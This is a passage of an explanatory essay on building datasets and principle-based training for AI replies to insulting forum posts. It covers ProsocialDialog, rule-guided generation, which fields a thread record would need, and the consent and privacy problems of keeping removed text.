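These models are now outdated. Cosmo-XL's low scores don't prove that ProsocialDialog was bad training data, because GPT-4 was a much stronger model and nobody had trained Cosmo-XL to moderate. The gap between participants' and observers' judgements still matters to anyone who plans to use human checks. Either the participants had calmed down more than their messages showed, as Cho and colleagues believe, or they judged their own behaviour too generously.

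### Writing principles for a model to apply

The rules of thumb in ProsocialDialog were an early version of the last method, in which people write general principles and a model produces the examples. Kim and colleagues trained a model to suggest a rule for each conversation and added its suggestions to GPT-3's prompt. Judges chose replies written with a rule roughly two to three times as often as replies written without one. Anthropic now uses its constitution for Claude in a similar way to produce training conversations and rankings, on a much larger scale.

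For the home-server case, a developer might write three principles: keep the fix in the reply, don't comment on the asker's character, and mention the insult at most once. A model could then answer thousands of real forum insults, and a second model could rank its answers. The developer would not need the original helpers' replies or the outcomes of the threads. The answers could also include the reasoning behind them. In Kutasov and colleagues' study, including reasoning made training examples much more effective.

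Most of the ProsocialDialog workers were white, liberal-leaning Americans, and the paper warns that the rules they wrote may not suit other cultures. A forum that lets long-time members be curt would probably write different rules.

The method also doesn't test whether a reply that follows the principles calms anyone. A ranking model can check that the reply includes the fix and leaves out the lecture, but its ranking doesn't show how someone who has lost a year of photographs would react. The most sensible plan is probably to use principles to write candidate replies to real insults, then test the best ones on people who have agreed to take part.

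### What a usable dataset would record

Existing forum collections usually lack several of the things these methods need. The table shows what a record of the home-server thread could include.

| Item | Example entry | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Removed text, where keeping it is lawful | "Did you even read my post, you idiot?" | The reply makes no sense without it |
| Rule applied | No insults | Separates hostility from removals for things like low karma |
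| Community | Home-server forum, tolerant of curt veterans | Allows matching with similar threads |
| Moderator intervention and its time | Removal after one hour, with a public reminder | Keeps the helper from getting credit for the moderator's work |
| Role of each writer | Asker, helper, moderator, bystander | Identifies the insulted person's own reply |
| Later outcome | Asker returned, the script worked, no more insults that month | Covers the task as well as the mood |

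The timing of a moderator's intervention is easy to overlook. If a moderator warned the asker ten minutes after the helper replied, and the asker apologized an hour later, a dataset without the warning would make the apology look like a result of the helper's reply.

The most useful entries are also the most sensitive. Hong and colleagues treated Reddit as a public space whose users consent to share their data with third parties, and encrypted usernames. But accepting a website's terms is weak consent to having one's worst moment become a training example. Hiding the username doesn't help much if anyone can find the author by searching for the exact words. Removed text needs even more protection because republishing it would undo the removal. A developer could keep it out of any public release and let researchers apply for access, as the crisis counselling service does with its conversations.

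Paid role-play solves the consent problem more cleanly. Cho and colleagues paid participants $1.50 per conversation, so participant payments for 10,000 conversations would total $15,000. Some participants found acting as someone else emotionally taxing. A person pretending to have lost a year of photographs may also forgive the helper more easily than someone who really lost them.

Deletion requests are the hardest to reconcile with keeping complete threads. If the asker deletes the insult and asks the developer to delete it too, the developer should remove the whole exchange, not just the insult, from the dataset and the next training run. To do this, the developer has to keep a private link between each example and its source, which is itself a privacy risk.
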